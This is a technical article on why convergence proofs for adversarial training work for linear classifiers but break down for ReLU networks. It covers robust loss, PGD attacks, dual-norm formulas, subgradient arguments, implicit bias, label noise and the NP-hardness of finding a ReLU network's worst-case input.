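# Why adversarial training of ReLU networks is harder to analyse than that of linear models

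## Adversarial training, ReLU networks and the standard convergence proof

Adversarial training fits a classifier so that small, deliberately chosen changes to an input do not change its prediction. It lowers the loss on perturbed copies of the training examples, rather than on the originals as ordinary training does, and an algorithm recomputes these copies against the current model at every round. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gave the method its present form, which is to find the weights that minimise the highest loss an allowed perturbation can cause. After ordinary training, one of the paper's networks for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, classified 99.2% of the unaltered test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 6.4% when a one-step attack shifted the pixels by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. After adversarial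 training, accuracy against the strongest attack tested was 89.3% on MNIST and 45.8% on the harder CIFAR10 photographs, where the perturbation was smaller.

In such experiments the training loss on perturbed inputs goes down steadily. How hard it is to prove that it must go down depends on the model. For a linear model, the worst perturbation has a formula and the training problem is convex, so ordinary convex optimisation applies. Many neural networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones by zero. The usual proof fails for these networks in several separate places.

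### The robust loss and the attack

Take $n$ training examples $(x_i, y_i)$, a model $f_W(x)$ with weights $W$ and a single number as output, and a loss $\ell(f, y)$ that is convex in the output, such as the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-yf})$ for labels $y = \pm 1$. Around each input lies a perturbation set $B(x)$, which contains the inputs that an adversary may put in its place. Usually it is a ball of radius $\varepsilon$, either in Euclidean distance or in the maximum norm, where no coordinate may change by more than $\varepsilon$. The robust loss is the average of the worst losses:

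$$L_*(W) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \max_{x' \in B(x_i)} \ell(f_W(x'), y_i).$$

The inner maximisation is the search inside the sum, with the weights held fixed. If $L_*(W)$ is close to zero, no allowed perturbation of any training example produces a large loss.

For a network the exact maximum is usually out of reach, so training relies on an attack: a rule $\mathcal{A}$ that takes the current weights and an example and returns some point of the perturbation set. Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, define the loss under the attack as

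$$L_{\mathcal{A}}(W) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell\big(f_W(\mathcal{A}(W, x_i, y_i)), y_i\big)$$

and call it the surrogate loss. Their definition is broad on purpose. A rule that leaves every input alone counts as an attack and gives back the ordinary training loss, while a rule that always finds the maximum gives the robust loss. In every case $L_{\mathcal{A}}(W) \le L_*(W)$, so a small loss under one attack is no proof that a better attack would fail.

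The most common attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at a random point of the perturbation set and repeats

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{B(x)}\big(x^k + s\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x \ell(f_W(x^k), y)\big).$$

The sign of the gradient moves every coordinate by the step $s$ in the direction that raises the loss, and the projection $\Pi$ returns the result to the nearest allowed point. In the maximum norm, the projection simply clips each coordinate. The word "descent" is correct if the method is seen as minimising the negative loss. For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of size 0.01.

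Adversarial training alternates two loops, which Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020), in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, write out as follows. At round $t$ the inner loop runs through the examples and computes $\tilde{x}_i = \mathcal{A}(W_t, x_i, y_i)$ for each. The outer loop then takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ on the weights:

$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \nabla_W\, \ell(f_W(\tilde{x}_i), y_i)\Big|_{W = W_t}.$$

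As Zhang and colleagues point out, this gradient treats the perturbed inputs as constants, although the attack has just computed them from $W_t$. The algorithm omits the chain-rule term for how $\tilde{x}_i$ changes with the weights. Danskin's theorem, a classical result on the derivative of a maximum, justifies this omission for exact maximisers of continuously differentiable losses, but ReLU networks under PGD meet neither condition. The outer step is therefore not obviously a descent step for $L_*$, and the gradient it uses is not in general the gradient of $L_{\mathcal{A}}$.

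### Gates and activation patterns

Write $\sigma(z) = \max\{z, 0\}$ for the ReLU function. Most of the theory concerns a network with one hidden layer of $m$ units:

$$f_W(x) = \sum_{r=1}^m a_r\, \sigma(\langle w_r, x\rangle + b_r).$$

Zhang and colleagues train only the hidden weights $w_r$ and leave the output weights $a_r$ and biases $b_r$ at their random starting values. Many other analyses also fix the output weights, because ReLU is then the only thing that makes the network nonlinear in the trained weights.

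The gate $g_r$ of a unit is the derivative of its ReLU: 1 if $\langle w_r, x\rangle + b_r$ is positive, 0 if it is negative. At exactly zero there is a kink and no derivative exists; a common convention puts 0 there. With gates the network reads $f_W(x) = \sum_r a_r g_r (\langle w_r, x\rangle + b_r)$, and its gradients are

$$\nabla_{w_r} f_W(x) = a_r g_r\, x, \qquad \nabla_x f_W(x) = \sum_r a_r g_r\, w_r.$$

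The activation pattern is the list of all gates on one input. While the pattern stays the same, the output is linear in the input (up to a constant) for fixed weights, and linear in the weights for a fixed input.

A network with two ReLU units and inputs in the plane is enough to show this. Let $w_1 = (1,0)$ and $w_2 = (0,1)$, with zero biases and output weights $+1$ and $-1$, so that $f(x) = \sigma(x_1) - \sigma(x_2)$. The coordinate axes divide the plane into four regions.

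| Activation pattern | Region | Output | Gradient in the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | $x_1 > 0,\ x_2 > 0$ | $x_1 - x_2$ | $(1, -1)$ |
| (1, 0) | $x_1 > 0,\ x_2 < 0$ | $x_1$ | $(1, 0)$ |
| (0, 1) | $x_1 < 0,\ x_2 > 0$ | $-x_2$ | $(0, -1)$ |
| (0, 0) | $x_1 < 0,\ x_2 < 0$ | $0$ | $(0, 0)$ |

If the input is $(0.2, 0.1)$ and the adversary can change each coordinate by up to 0.3, the allowed square runs from $-0.1$ to $0.5$ in the first coordinate and from $-0.2$ to $0.4$ in the second. It therefore overlaps all four regions, including the one where the gradient is zero and an attack has no direction to follow.

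The number of activation regions grows quickly with the number of units. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, show that each region is convex and recall that one hidden layer of $m$ units in general position divides a $d$-dimensional input space into $\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{m}{i}$ regions. In the plane, two units give 4 regions and a hundred give 5,051. When $m \le d$, all $2^m$ activation patterns occur. Deep networks could in principle have far more regions, but in two-dimensional slices through the input space of networks trained on MNIST, Hanin and Rolnick counted about half the square of the number of units, with little change during training.

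If we fix the input $x$ instead of the weights, the equation $\langle w_r, x\rangle + b_r = 0$ defines a hyperplane in the space of the weights $w_r$. Each training input defines one such hyperplane. Under adversarial training these hyperplanes shift from round to round, because the attack keeps replacing the inputs that define them.

### The standard proof in three steps

The usual argument that gradient descent succeeds starts from smoothness. A function $F$ is $L$-smooth if its gradient changes at most in proportion to the distance moved, $\|\nabla F(W) - \nabla F(V)\| \le L\|W - V\|$. (A bare $L$ is always this constant; the losses carry a subscript.) Garrigos and Gower (2023), in *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods*, integrate this inequality along the segment from $W$ to $V$ and obtain

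$$F(V) \le F(W) + \langle \nabla F(W), V - W\rangle + \tfrac{L}{2}\|V - W\|^2.$$

Putting in the gradient step $V = W - \eta\nabla F(W)$ gives the descent lemma:

$$F(W - \eta\nabla F(W)) \le F(W) - \eta\Big(1 - \frac{\eta L}{2}\Big)\|\nabla F(W)\|^2.$$

For any step size $\eta$ up to $1/L$, the bracket is at least one half, so each step lowers $F$ by at least $\tfrac{\eta}{2}\|\nabla F(W)\|^2$. The parabola $F(w) = \tfrac{L}{2}w^2$ shows why the curvature limits the step size. Each step multiplies $w$ by $1 - \eta L$, so $\eta = 1/L$ reaches the minimum in one step, while any $\eta$ above $2/L$ makes the iterates diverge.

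If $F$ is bounded below, the guaranteed decreases must have a finite sum, so the gradient must become small. Adding them up over $T$ steps shows that the smallest squared gradient norm among those steps is at most $2(F(W_0) - \inf F)/(\eta T)$. But the gradient can also be small near a saddle or on a plateau far above the minimum.

Convexity, the second ingredient, rules this out. A function is convex if every chord lies on or above its graph. A differentiable convex function also lies on or above all its tangents, so if $W^*$ is a minimiser, $F(W) - F(W^*) \le \|\nabla F(W)\|\,\|W - W^*\|$. A small gradient at bounded distance from a minimiser therefore implies a nearly optimal value. For step sizes $\eta$ up to $1/L$, Garrigos and Gower prove that after $t$ steps $F$ exceeds its minimum by at most $\|W_0 - W^*\|^2/(2\eta t)$.

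A weaker condition can replace convexity. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality asks that

$$F(W) - \inf F \le \frac{1}{2\mu}\|\nabla F(W)\|^2$$

for some $\mu > 0$, so that the gradient can vanish only at a global minimum. Combined with the descent lemma, it makes the excess shrink by a factor $1 - \eta\mu$ at every step. The function $t^2 + 3\sin^2 t$ satisfies it without being convex. So does the squared loss of a nonlinear model if the matrix of derivatives of its $n$ outputs with respect to the weights keeps full row rank, with a uniform margin; this needs at least as many weights as examples. Earlier proofs for ordinary training of very wide networks, whose weights barely move (lazy training), rest on a local version of this idea.

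The argument so far covers only the training examples. To extend it to new data, *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) bounds the excess test loss by an optimisation gap plus a generalisation gap. One way to control the generalisation gap is concentration, which means that with enough examples, training and test averages lie close together for all functions the model can represent at once. The other way is uniform stability. If exchanging one training example changes the expected loss of the trained model at any point by at most $\kappa$, the expected generalisation gap is also at most $\kappa$. For a convex, $L$-smooth loss whose gradients have norm at most $G$, stochastic gradient descent with step size $\eta \le 1/L$ gives $\kappa = 2G^2\eta T/n$ after $T$ steps on $n$ training examples. Smoothness keeps two runs on nearly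 identical data from drifting apart, so a kink in the loss undermines the stability bound as well as the descent lemma.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. If one fails, the proof no longer applies, but training often still succeeds. Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues (2026) note in *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* that practical networks typically train at the "edge of stability", where the largest curvature hovers around $2/\eta$ and the loss falls overall but rises on some steps.

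### Two sources of difficulty

Some of the trouble comes from the inner maximisation and would arise with any model. The function $\theta\delta$ is perfectly smooth in both variables, yet its maximum over $|\delta| \le \varepsilon$ is $\varepsilon|\theta|$, which has a kink at zero. Xiao and colleagues put a number on the effect. Suppose the ordinary loss is smooth in the weights and its weight gradient changes at rate at most $L_x$ as the input moves. Then the worst-case loss of an example has (sub)gradients that differ by at most

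$$L\|W - V\| + 2L_x\varepsilon.$$

The second term does not shrink as $W$ and $V$ get closer, and it vanishes only when the perturbation radius goes to zero. In the convex case it adds $2GL_x\varepsilon\eta T$ to the stability bound, and more data does not reduce this amount. An imperfect attack can be worse, because a tiny change in the weights may lead it to a distant perturbed input. Gao and colleagues note that $L_{\mathcal{A}}$ then need not be continuous.

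ReLU complicates the convergence proof even without an adversary. For example, the 2025 paper *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* models ReLU's kinks by adding an extra constant to the smoothness condition, and this constant remains when $\varepsilon = 0$. Four properties of ReLU cause the difficulty: its slope jumps at zero, its curvature is zero everywhere else, its slope is zero for negative inputs, and whether a unit is active depends on both the weights and the input.

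The jump removes smoothness, since an arbitrarily small change in $w_r$ can switch the unit's gradient from $0$ to $a_r x$. It can also remove convexity. For a single unit with input 1, label $+1$ and logistic loss, the loss is 0.693 at $w = -1$ and 0.313 at $w = 1$. Convexity would require the loss at the midpoint, $w = 0$, to be at most the average of these, 0.503, but it is 0.693.

The robust loss is known to be smooth again if the loss is strongly concave in the input, meaning that it curves downwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere. A ReLU network with a convex loss cannot meet this condition, because its output is linear in the input inside each activation region, and a convex loss of a linear function never curves downwards.

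A small example from Nguyen and colleagues shows the effect of the ReLU's flat negative side. They place three points at $-1$, $0$ and $1$ on a line with labels $+$, $-$, $+$, and fit the network $\sigma(wx + b) + \sigma(-wx + b) + c$. If $b \le -|w|$, both units are inactive on all three points, and neither $w$ nor $b$ receives any gradient. Gradient descent that enters this region never leaves it. Only $c$ still changes, and its best value, $\log 2$, gives a total loss of $\log\tfrac{27}{4} \approx 1.91$. By contrast, setting $w = 2s$, $b = 0$, $c = -s$ classifies every point correctly with margin $s$, and the loss tends to zero as $s$ grows. Some parameter settings therefore have zero gradient but a large excess loss, so no Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality can hold over the whole weight space.

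In the same network, when $|w| > |b|$, training is equivalent to logistic regression on three feature vectors. The middle point's vector depends on the sign of $b$, because the point activates both units if $b$ is positive and neither otherwise. The data set that the algorithm effectively fits can therefore change from step to step even though the inputs are fixed. In adversarial training the inputs change too, so a gate may flip because of the weight update, the attack or both together. A linear model has no gates, and the gradient of its output with respect to the weights is the input.

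ReLU is positively homogeneous, meaning that $\sigma(cz) = c\,\sigma(z)$ for every $c > 0$, and this often helps the analysis. In the two-layer network without biases, doubling all the hidden weights doubles the output, and the gradient formula above gives Euler's identity, $\langle \nabla_W f_W(x), W\rangle = f_W(x)$. The gradient of the output with respect to the weights is therefore nonzero wherever the output is nonzero. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, used homogeneity to show that in ordinary training, a smoothed margin, normalised by the size of the weights, keeps growing once the loss has fallen below a threshold. Their theorem covers ReLU networks trained by gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, but Nguyen and colleagues observe that for gradient descent with finite steps it requires a smooth network.

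## The linear model, where the worst attack has a formula

A linear classifier outputs $f_w(x) = \langle w, x\rangle$ and predicts the label $y \in \{-1, 1\}$ from the sign of this output. The margin of an example is $z = y\langle w, x\rangle$, which is positive when the prediction is right. We assume that the loss $\ell(z)$ is convex and decreasing in the margin, like the logistic loss, and that the adversary can add any $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$ to $x$. This norm is the Euclidean norm when $p = 2$ and the maximum norm when $p = \infty$.

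### The dual-norm formula

Because $\ell$ is decreasing, the perturbation that raises the loss most is the one that lowers the margin most. At the perturbed input the margin is $y\langle w, x\rangle + y\langle w, \delta\rangle$, and only the second term depends on $\delta$. Hölder's inequality gives $|\langle w, \delta\rangle| \le \|w\|_q\|\delta\|_p$, where the dual exponent $q$ satisfies $1/p + 1/q = 1$. The margin can therefore fall by at most $\varepsilon\|w\|_q$. Zou, Frei and Gu (2021), in *Provable Robustness of Adversarial Training for Learning Halfspaces with Noise*, write out a perturbation that reaches this limit:

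$$\delta_j = -\varepsilon\, y\,\mathrm{sgn}(w_j)\,\frac{|w_j|^{q-1}}{\|w\|_q^{q-1}}.$$

Multiplying by $y w_j$ and summing over the coordinates gives exactly $-\varepsilon\|w\|_q$. The worst-case loss of an example is therefore

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(y\langle w, x + \delta\rangle\big) = \ell\big(y\langle w, x\rangle - \varepsilon\|w\|_q\big).$$

For $w = (3, -1)$, $x = (1, 1)$ and $y = 1$, the margin is 2 and the logistic loss is 0.127. If the adversary can change each coordinate by up to 0.5, the worst input is $(0.5, 1.5)$, where the margin is $1.5 - 1.5 = 0$. The formula gives the same margin, $2 - 0.5\|w\|_1 = 2 - 0.5 \cdot 4 = 0$. The worst attack of the same radius in any other $\ell_p$ norm lowers the margin less.

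| Attack norm | Dual norm of $w$ | Worst perturbation | Worst margin | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p = \infty$ | $\|w\|_1 = 4$ | $(-0.5,\ 0.5)$ | 0 | 0.693 |
| $p = 2$ | $\|w\|_2 \approx 3.16$ | $(-0.474,\ 0.158)$ | 0.419 | 0.505 |
| $p = 1$ | $\|w\|_\infty = 3$ | $(-0.5,\ 0)$ | 0.5 | 0.474 |

The formula for $\delta$ depends on the weights and the label but not the input, so all examples of one class move by the same vector. PGD finds this vector easily because the gradient of the loss with respect to the input is $\ell'(z)\,y\,w$, whose signs are the same at every point. In the maximum norm, every step therefore moves toward the same corner of the cube. A convergence proof can replace the attack with the formula, and the loss under the attack equals the robust loss.

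### Convexity and kinks

For a fixed $\delta$, the margin $y\langle w, x+\delta\rangle$ is linear in $w$, so the loss is convex in $w$. The worst-case loss is the maximum of these convex functions over $\delta$, so it is also convex. The perturbation that is worst at the midpoint of two weight vectors has a loss there no greater than the average of its losses at the two vectors, and each of those is at most the worst-case loss at that vector. This argument relies on linearity in the weights but not on the dual-norm formula.

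The norm in the formula creates kinks. *Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis* (Xiao, Qin and colleagues, 2022) locates them for linear regression, and they are in the same places here because the norms are the same. Euclidean attacks create a kink only at $w = 0$, while maximum-norm attacks create one wherever a coordinate of $w$ is zero.

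If the second weight in the example above varies, so that $w = (3, t)$, the worst margin is $1.5 + t - 0.5|t|$. Its slope in $t$ drops from 1.5 to 0.5 as $t$ passes zero, and the slope of the logistic loss jumps from $-0.274$ to $-0.091$ at the same point.

Even a single kink at the origin rules out a global smoothness constant. For Euclidean attacks and the logistic loss, Charles, Wright and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, bound the curvature at $w \ne 0$ by

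$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\|w\|} + (\|x\| + \varepsilon)^2.$$

The first term has no upper limit as $w$ approaches zero, so no fixed step size satisfies the descent lemma everywhere.

### A proof that does not need descent

Convexity allows a different proof. A vector $g$ is a subgradient of a convex function $F$ at $w$ if

$$F(v) \ge F(w) + \langle g, v - w\rangle \quad \text{for every } v.$$

At a differentiable point the gradient is the only subgradient. At a kink there are many, and any of them will do.

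Adversarial training computes a subgradient of the robust loss. Let $\delta$ be the worst perturbation at $w$, and let $g = \ell'(y\langle w, x+\delta\rangle)\, y\,(x+\delta)$ be the gradient that treats the perturbed input as a constant. For any other weights $v$,

$$\max_{\|\delta'\|_p \le \varepsilon} \ell(y\langle v, x+\delta'\rangle) \ \ge\ \ell(y\langle v, x+\delta\rangle) \ \ge\ \ell(y\langle w, x+\delta\rangle) + \langle g, v-w\rangle.$$

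The first inequality holds because $\delta$ is still an allowed perturbation at $v$, though perhaps no longer the worst. The second is the tangent inequality, which applies because the loss is convex in the margin and the margin is linear in the weights. Since $\delta$ is the worst perturbation at $w$, the term $\ell(y\langle w, x+\delta\rangle)$ is the robust loss there. The algorithm therefore doesn't need the chain-rule term it leaves out, even at a kink.

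The convergence proof tracks the distance to some comparison weights $v$ instead of the loss. Suppose all the subgradients have norm at most $G$. Expanding the square after one step $w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta g_t$ and applying the subgradient inequality gives

$$\|w_{t+1} - v\|^2 \le \|w_t - v\|^2 - 2\eta\big(L_*(w_t) - L_*(v)\big) + \eta^2 G^2.$$

Whenever the robust loss exceeds $L_*(v)$ by more than $\eta G^2/2$, the step brings the weights closer to $v$. Summing over $T$ steps cancels the intermediate distances and leaves

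$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(L_*(w_t) - L_*(v)\big) \le \frac{\|w_0 - v\|^2}{2\eta T} + \frac{\eta G^2}{2}.$$

With $\eta = \|w_0 - v\|/(G\sqrt{T})$, the right-hand side is $G\|w_0 - v\|/\sqrt{T}$, so for at least one of the iterates, the value of $L_*$ exceeds $L_*(v)$ by at most this amount.

The loss may rise on individual steps. On $F(w) = |w|$ with step size 0.4, an iterate at 0.1 moves to $-0.3$, then back to 0.1, and repeats this cycle forever. The loss alternates between 0.1 and 0.3, so its average is 0.2, which equals the term $\eta G^2/2$. A smaller step size reduces this error but needs more steps to cover the initial distance.

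Zou and colleagues use this argument to bound the number of steps. Suppose the inputs have $p$-norm at most 1, the loss has slope at most 1, and $\varepsilon \le 1$. Adversarial training then comes within $\tau$ of $L_*(v)$ in at most $4H\|w_0 - v\|^2/\tau^2$ steps of size $\tau/(4H)$, where $H = 4$ for $p \le 2$ and $H = 4d$ for $p > 2$. The comparison weights $v$ need not minimise the robust loss, which is useful because on separable data it often has no minimiser.

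### Faster rates on separable data

The rate $1/\sqrt{T}$ is slower than the $1/t$ that gradient descent achieves on smooth convex functions. Charles and colleagues nearly achieve the faster rate for logistic regression with Euclidean attacks. They assume that a linear classifier through the origin separates the training data and that all inputs have norm at most 1. The geometric margin of a classifier is the distance from its decision boundary to the nearest training point. Let $\gamma$ be the largest possible geometric margin and $u$ the unit weight vector that achieves it. The attack radius $\varepsilon$ must be smaller than $\gamma$.

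Under these assumptions, $u$ also classifies every perturbed example correctly, since $y\langle u, x+\delta\rangle \ge \gamma - \varepsilon > 0$. Each training step adds a positive combination of the vectors $y_i(x_i+\delta_i)$ to the weights, so $\langle w_t, u\rangle$ increases at every step. If training starts at zero with a first step of size 1, then $\|w_t\| \ge (\gamma-\varepsilon)/2$ from then on, and the weights never return to the kink. The curvature along the way is at most $2\varepsilon/(\gamma-\varepsilon) + (1+\varepsilon)^2$, and the descent lemma applies for step sizes up to the inverse of this number. With a constant step size $\eta$ in that range,

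$$L_*(w_t) \le \frac{1}{t} + \frac{1}{\eta(t-1)}\left(\frac{1}{4} + \frac{(\ln t)^2}{(\gamma-\varepsilon)^2}\right).$$

The guarantee weakens as $\varepsilon$ approaches $\gamma$, both because of the last term and because the permitted step size shrinks. For $\gamma = 0.5$, the largest permitted step falls from 0.28 at $\varepsilon = 0.25$ to 0.05 at $\varepsilon = 0.45$.

Once the robust loss is below $(\ln 2)/n$, no single example can have a worst-case loss above $\ln 2$, so every worst-case margin is at least zero and the geometric margin is at least $\varepsilon$. The number of steps this takes is polynomial in $n$ and $1/(\gamma-\varepsilon)$. Charles and colleagues show that the perceptron, which updates only on mistakes, stops after at most $\big((1+\varepsilon)/(\gamma-\varepsilon)\big)^2$ updates when trained on worst-case inputs. For $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.25$, this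 bound is 25 updates.

Ordinary gradient descent can take exponentially longer to reach a large geometric margin. Charles and colleagues illustrate this with a single training example, $x = (1, 0)$ with label $+1$, and initial weights $(0, c)$. The gradient on the clean example never touches the second weight, while the first grows only logarithmically. For $c = 3$ and step size 1, it takes about 9,000 steps to reach a geometric margin of 0.95. Under attacks of radius 0.95 the training input also has a second coordinate, which shrinks the second weight, and the same step size reaches that margin in five steps. (The theorem's guarantee would require a much smaller step.)

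### Which classifier training selects

Many classifiers separate the same data, and an algorithm's implicit bias is its tendency to pick a particular one. *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2019) studies this bias for the exponential loss $e^{-z}$. When $\varepsilon < \gamma$, the robust loss has infimum zero but no minimiser, so the weights grow without limit and only their direction can converge. Under Euclidean attacks, this direction converges to $u$, the classifier with the largest geometric margin. Ordinary training converges to the same direction.

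Adversarial training can align the weights with $u$ much faster. After $T$ steps, the gap $1 - \langle w_T/\|w_T\|, u\rangle$ is of order $1/\sqrt{T}$ up to logarithmic factors, compared with $1/\log T$ for ordinary training. This rate holds only if the attack radius $\varepsilon$ depends on the number of steps, with $\gamma - \varepsilon$ shrinking roughly like $1/\sqrt{T}$. Choosing such a radius requires knowing $\gamma$ almost exactly before training, so the result is more useful for explaining the speedup than for achieving it in practice.

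For other attack norms the limit is a different classifier, namely the unit vector $w$ that maximises

$$\min_i \big( y_i\langle w, x_i\rangle - \varepsilon\|w\|_q \big).$$

Li and colleagues prove that adversarial training converges to it at rate $1/\log t$ when $\varepsilon$ is below the largest margin measured in the attack norm. Above that threshold, the perturbed data are no longer separable. The robust loss then has a unique finite minimiser, and adversarial training is equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty on $\|w\|_q$.

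### Label noise

If some labels are wrong, the data may not be separable. The subgradient argument still shows that the robust loss approaches its infimum, but a low logistic loss does not guarantee few mistakes. Zou and colleagues bound the robust classification error, the probability that some allowed perturbation makes the classifier mislabel a new example. Let OPT be the lowest robust error that any linear classifier through the origin achieves.

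For the logistic loss and Euclidean attacks, they prove an error of order $\sqrt{\mathrm{OPT}}$ up to logarithmic factors. If the best possible error, OPT, is 1%, the guaranteed error is of order 10%. For attacks in the maximum norm, the bound also depends on the dimension $d$ and becomes $d^{1/4}\sqrt{\mathrm{OPT}} + d^{1/2}\,\mathrm{OPT}$. Both bounds assume that the input distribution does not concentrate near any hyperplane and has enough mass around the origin, as Gaussian and other log-concave distributions do after standardisation. If instead the best classifier keeps all inputs, including those it misclassifies, at least a fixed distance from its boundary, the guaranteed error is proportional to OPT for attacks smaller than that distance.

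A bounded, non-convex loss does better because it tends to 2 for very negative margins, so a mislabelled point far from the boundary has little influence. With this loss and normalised weights, Zou and colleagues obtain an error of order OPT for Euclidean attacks and at worst $d^{1/4}\,\mathrm{OPT}$ for maximum-norm attacks, under further restrictions on the noise and the attack radius. The subgradient inequality no longer holds, so their proof instead shows that the angle to the best classifier shrinks. *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* (2020) shows that efficient robust learning is possible for attacks in any $p$-norm if the labels flip at random.

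### Retraining fully against each attack

These convergence results all concern training that recomputes the attack after every gradient step. Training to completion on each set of perturbed inputs can fail even for linear models. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) treats this procedure as a game in which the adversary and classifier take turns, each playing its best response to the other's last move. The classifier minimises the hinge loss $\max(0, 1-z)$ plus a penalty on $\|w\|^2$. The features are independent given the label, and feature $j$ has mean $y\mu_j$. A maximum-norm adversary can reverse the sign of this mean if $|\mu_j| < \varepsilon$.

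One feature is enough to show what goes wrong. Let $x = 0.1y$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, with penalty $w^2/2$. If $w$ is positive, the attack moves the feature to $-0.1y$, and the best response is $w = -0.1$. The attack then moves the feature to $0.3y$, and the best response is $w = 0.3$. The two values alternate for ever. Substituting the formula for the attack before minimising gives

$$1 - 0.1w + 0.2|w| + \tfrac{1}{2}w^2,$$

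which has its minimum at $w = 0$.

Balcan and colleagues prove the general version. Under alternating best responses, the weight of every such feature changes sign or becomes zero from one round to the next, and the weights do not converge if there are enough of these features and the penalty is large enough. Minimising the closed-form robust loss gives all these features zero weight. The game also has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of moves from which neither side gains by deviating alone. Every equilibrium has the same classifier, which also gives these features zero weight. In one equilibrium, the adversary shifts the weak features just far enough to make their means zero, although it could shift them further.

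In an experiment with 2,000 features, one reliable feature agreed with the label 70% of the time and the others were weak. Alternating training reached 100% accuracy on clean data and 0% under attack, while training with the closed-form attack reached 70% on both.

These failures are consistent with the subgradient argument. With the perturbations frozen, the loss equals the robust loss at the current weights and is no greater elsewhere. Its slope there is a subgradient of the robust loss, but its minimum may be far from that of the robust loss. In the one-feature example, the weight settles within about $0.3\eta$ of zero if the attack is recomputed after each small gradient step. When Balcan and colleagues trained linear classifiers to separate the digits 0 and 1 in MNIST, alternating training with one gradient step per round produced classifiers about as robust as the closed-form version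 did. Robust accuracy was 10 points lower with two steps and almost 20 points lower with three.

Keeping the old adversarial examples does not solve the problem in general. Charles and colleagues consider an update that returns any classifier that correctly labels the original data and all perturbed examples so far. In the worst case, the geometric margin stays small for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the dimension, even with two training points.

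### The facts behind the linear proofs

The convergence proofs for linear models draw on the following facts, none of which holds in general for a ReLU network:

- The inner maximisation has an exact solution, so the loss under the attack is the robust loss.
- The worst perturbation depends only on the weights and the label, and the input gradient leads to it from any starting point.
- The loss on a fixed perturbed input is convex in the weights, which makes the robust loss convex.
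- The gradient that treats the perturbed inputs as constants is a subgradient of the robust loss, and its inequality holds at any distance from the current weights.
- The kinks of the robust loss lie at places in weight space that do not depend on the data, and with Euclidean attacks on separable data the weights stay away from them.
- If the data are separable and the attack radius is below $\gamma$, moving the weights along one fixed direction $u$ raises the margins of all perturbed examples at once, whatever the current weights are.

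## Finding the worst input of a ReLU network

In a linear model, the weights and the label determine the worst perturbation. A ReLU network has a different slope in each activation region, so the most harmful direction can change inside a single perturbation set. If the loss decreases as the margin $y f_W(x')$ increases, the worst input is still the allowed point with the smallest margin, but the margin is now a piecewise-linear function of the input.

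### Searching region by region

The dual-norm formula gives the exact worst input when the network is linear on the whole perturbation set. A network with one hidden layer is linear there if no perturbation in the set can switch a hidden unit on or off. By Hölder's inequality, an attack of radius $\varepsilon$ in the $p$-norm changes the argument of unit $r$ by at most $\varepsilon\|w_r\|_q$, so no unit can switch if $|\langle w_r, x\rangle + b_r|$ exceeds this bound for every $r$.

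The earlier network $f(x) = \sigma(x_1) - \sigma(x_2)$ has margin 0.1 at the input $(0.2, 0.1)$ with label $+1$. Under maximum-norm attacks with $\varepsilon = 0.05$, neither gate can flip, and the margin falls to $0.1 - 0.05 \cdot 2 = 0$. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$, both gates can flip, and searching each region separately, including its boundaries, gives four candidates.

| Active units | Margin | Smallest value | Where |
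|---|---|---|---|
| Both | $x_1 - x_2$ | $-0.4$ | $(0,\ 0.4)$ |
| First only | $x_1$ | $0$ | $x_1 = 0$ |
| Second only | $-x_2$ | $-0.4$ | $x_2 = 0.4$ |
| None | $0$ | $0$ | everywhere |

The worst margin is $-0.4$, which raises the logistic loss from 0.644 to 0.913.

For maximum-norm attacks, standard algorithms can search one region efficiently, because the objective and constraints are linear and the search is therefore a linear program. Searching all the regions is difficult because there are so many. With one hidden layer of $m$ units and a fixed input dimension $d$, the number of regions grows like $m^d$, and $d$ is 784 for MNIST images. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, note that a solver that treats the two states of each ReLU as separate cases may have to split a network with $n$ units into $2^n$ sub-problems, which is about $10^{90}$ for 300 units.

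Katz and colleagues' solver, Reluplex, avoids much of this enumeration. It extends the simplex method for linear programs by temporarily allowing a unit's output to differ from the ReLU of its input, and it splits a unit into active and inactive cases only if repeated corrections fail. They used it to prove properties of prototype networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with 300 ReLUs but only five inputs. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) report in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that verifying such a network around a single input could still take a few hours, and that Reluplex could not verify even a small MNIST classifier.

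### NP-completeness

A decision problem is in NP if an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP reduces to it, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would imply P = NP. Katz and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network $N$ has an input that satisfies a property $\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is a conjunction of linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs.

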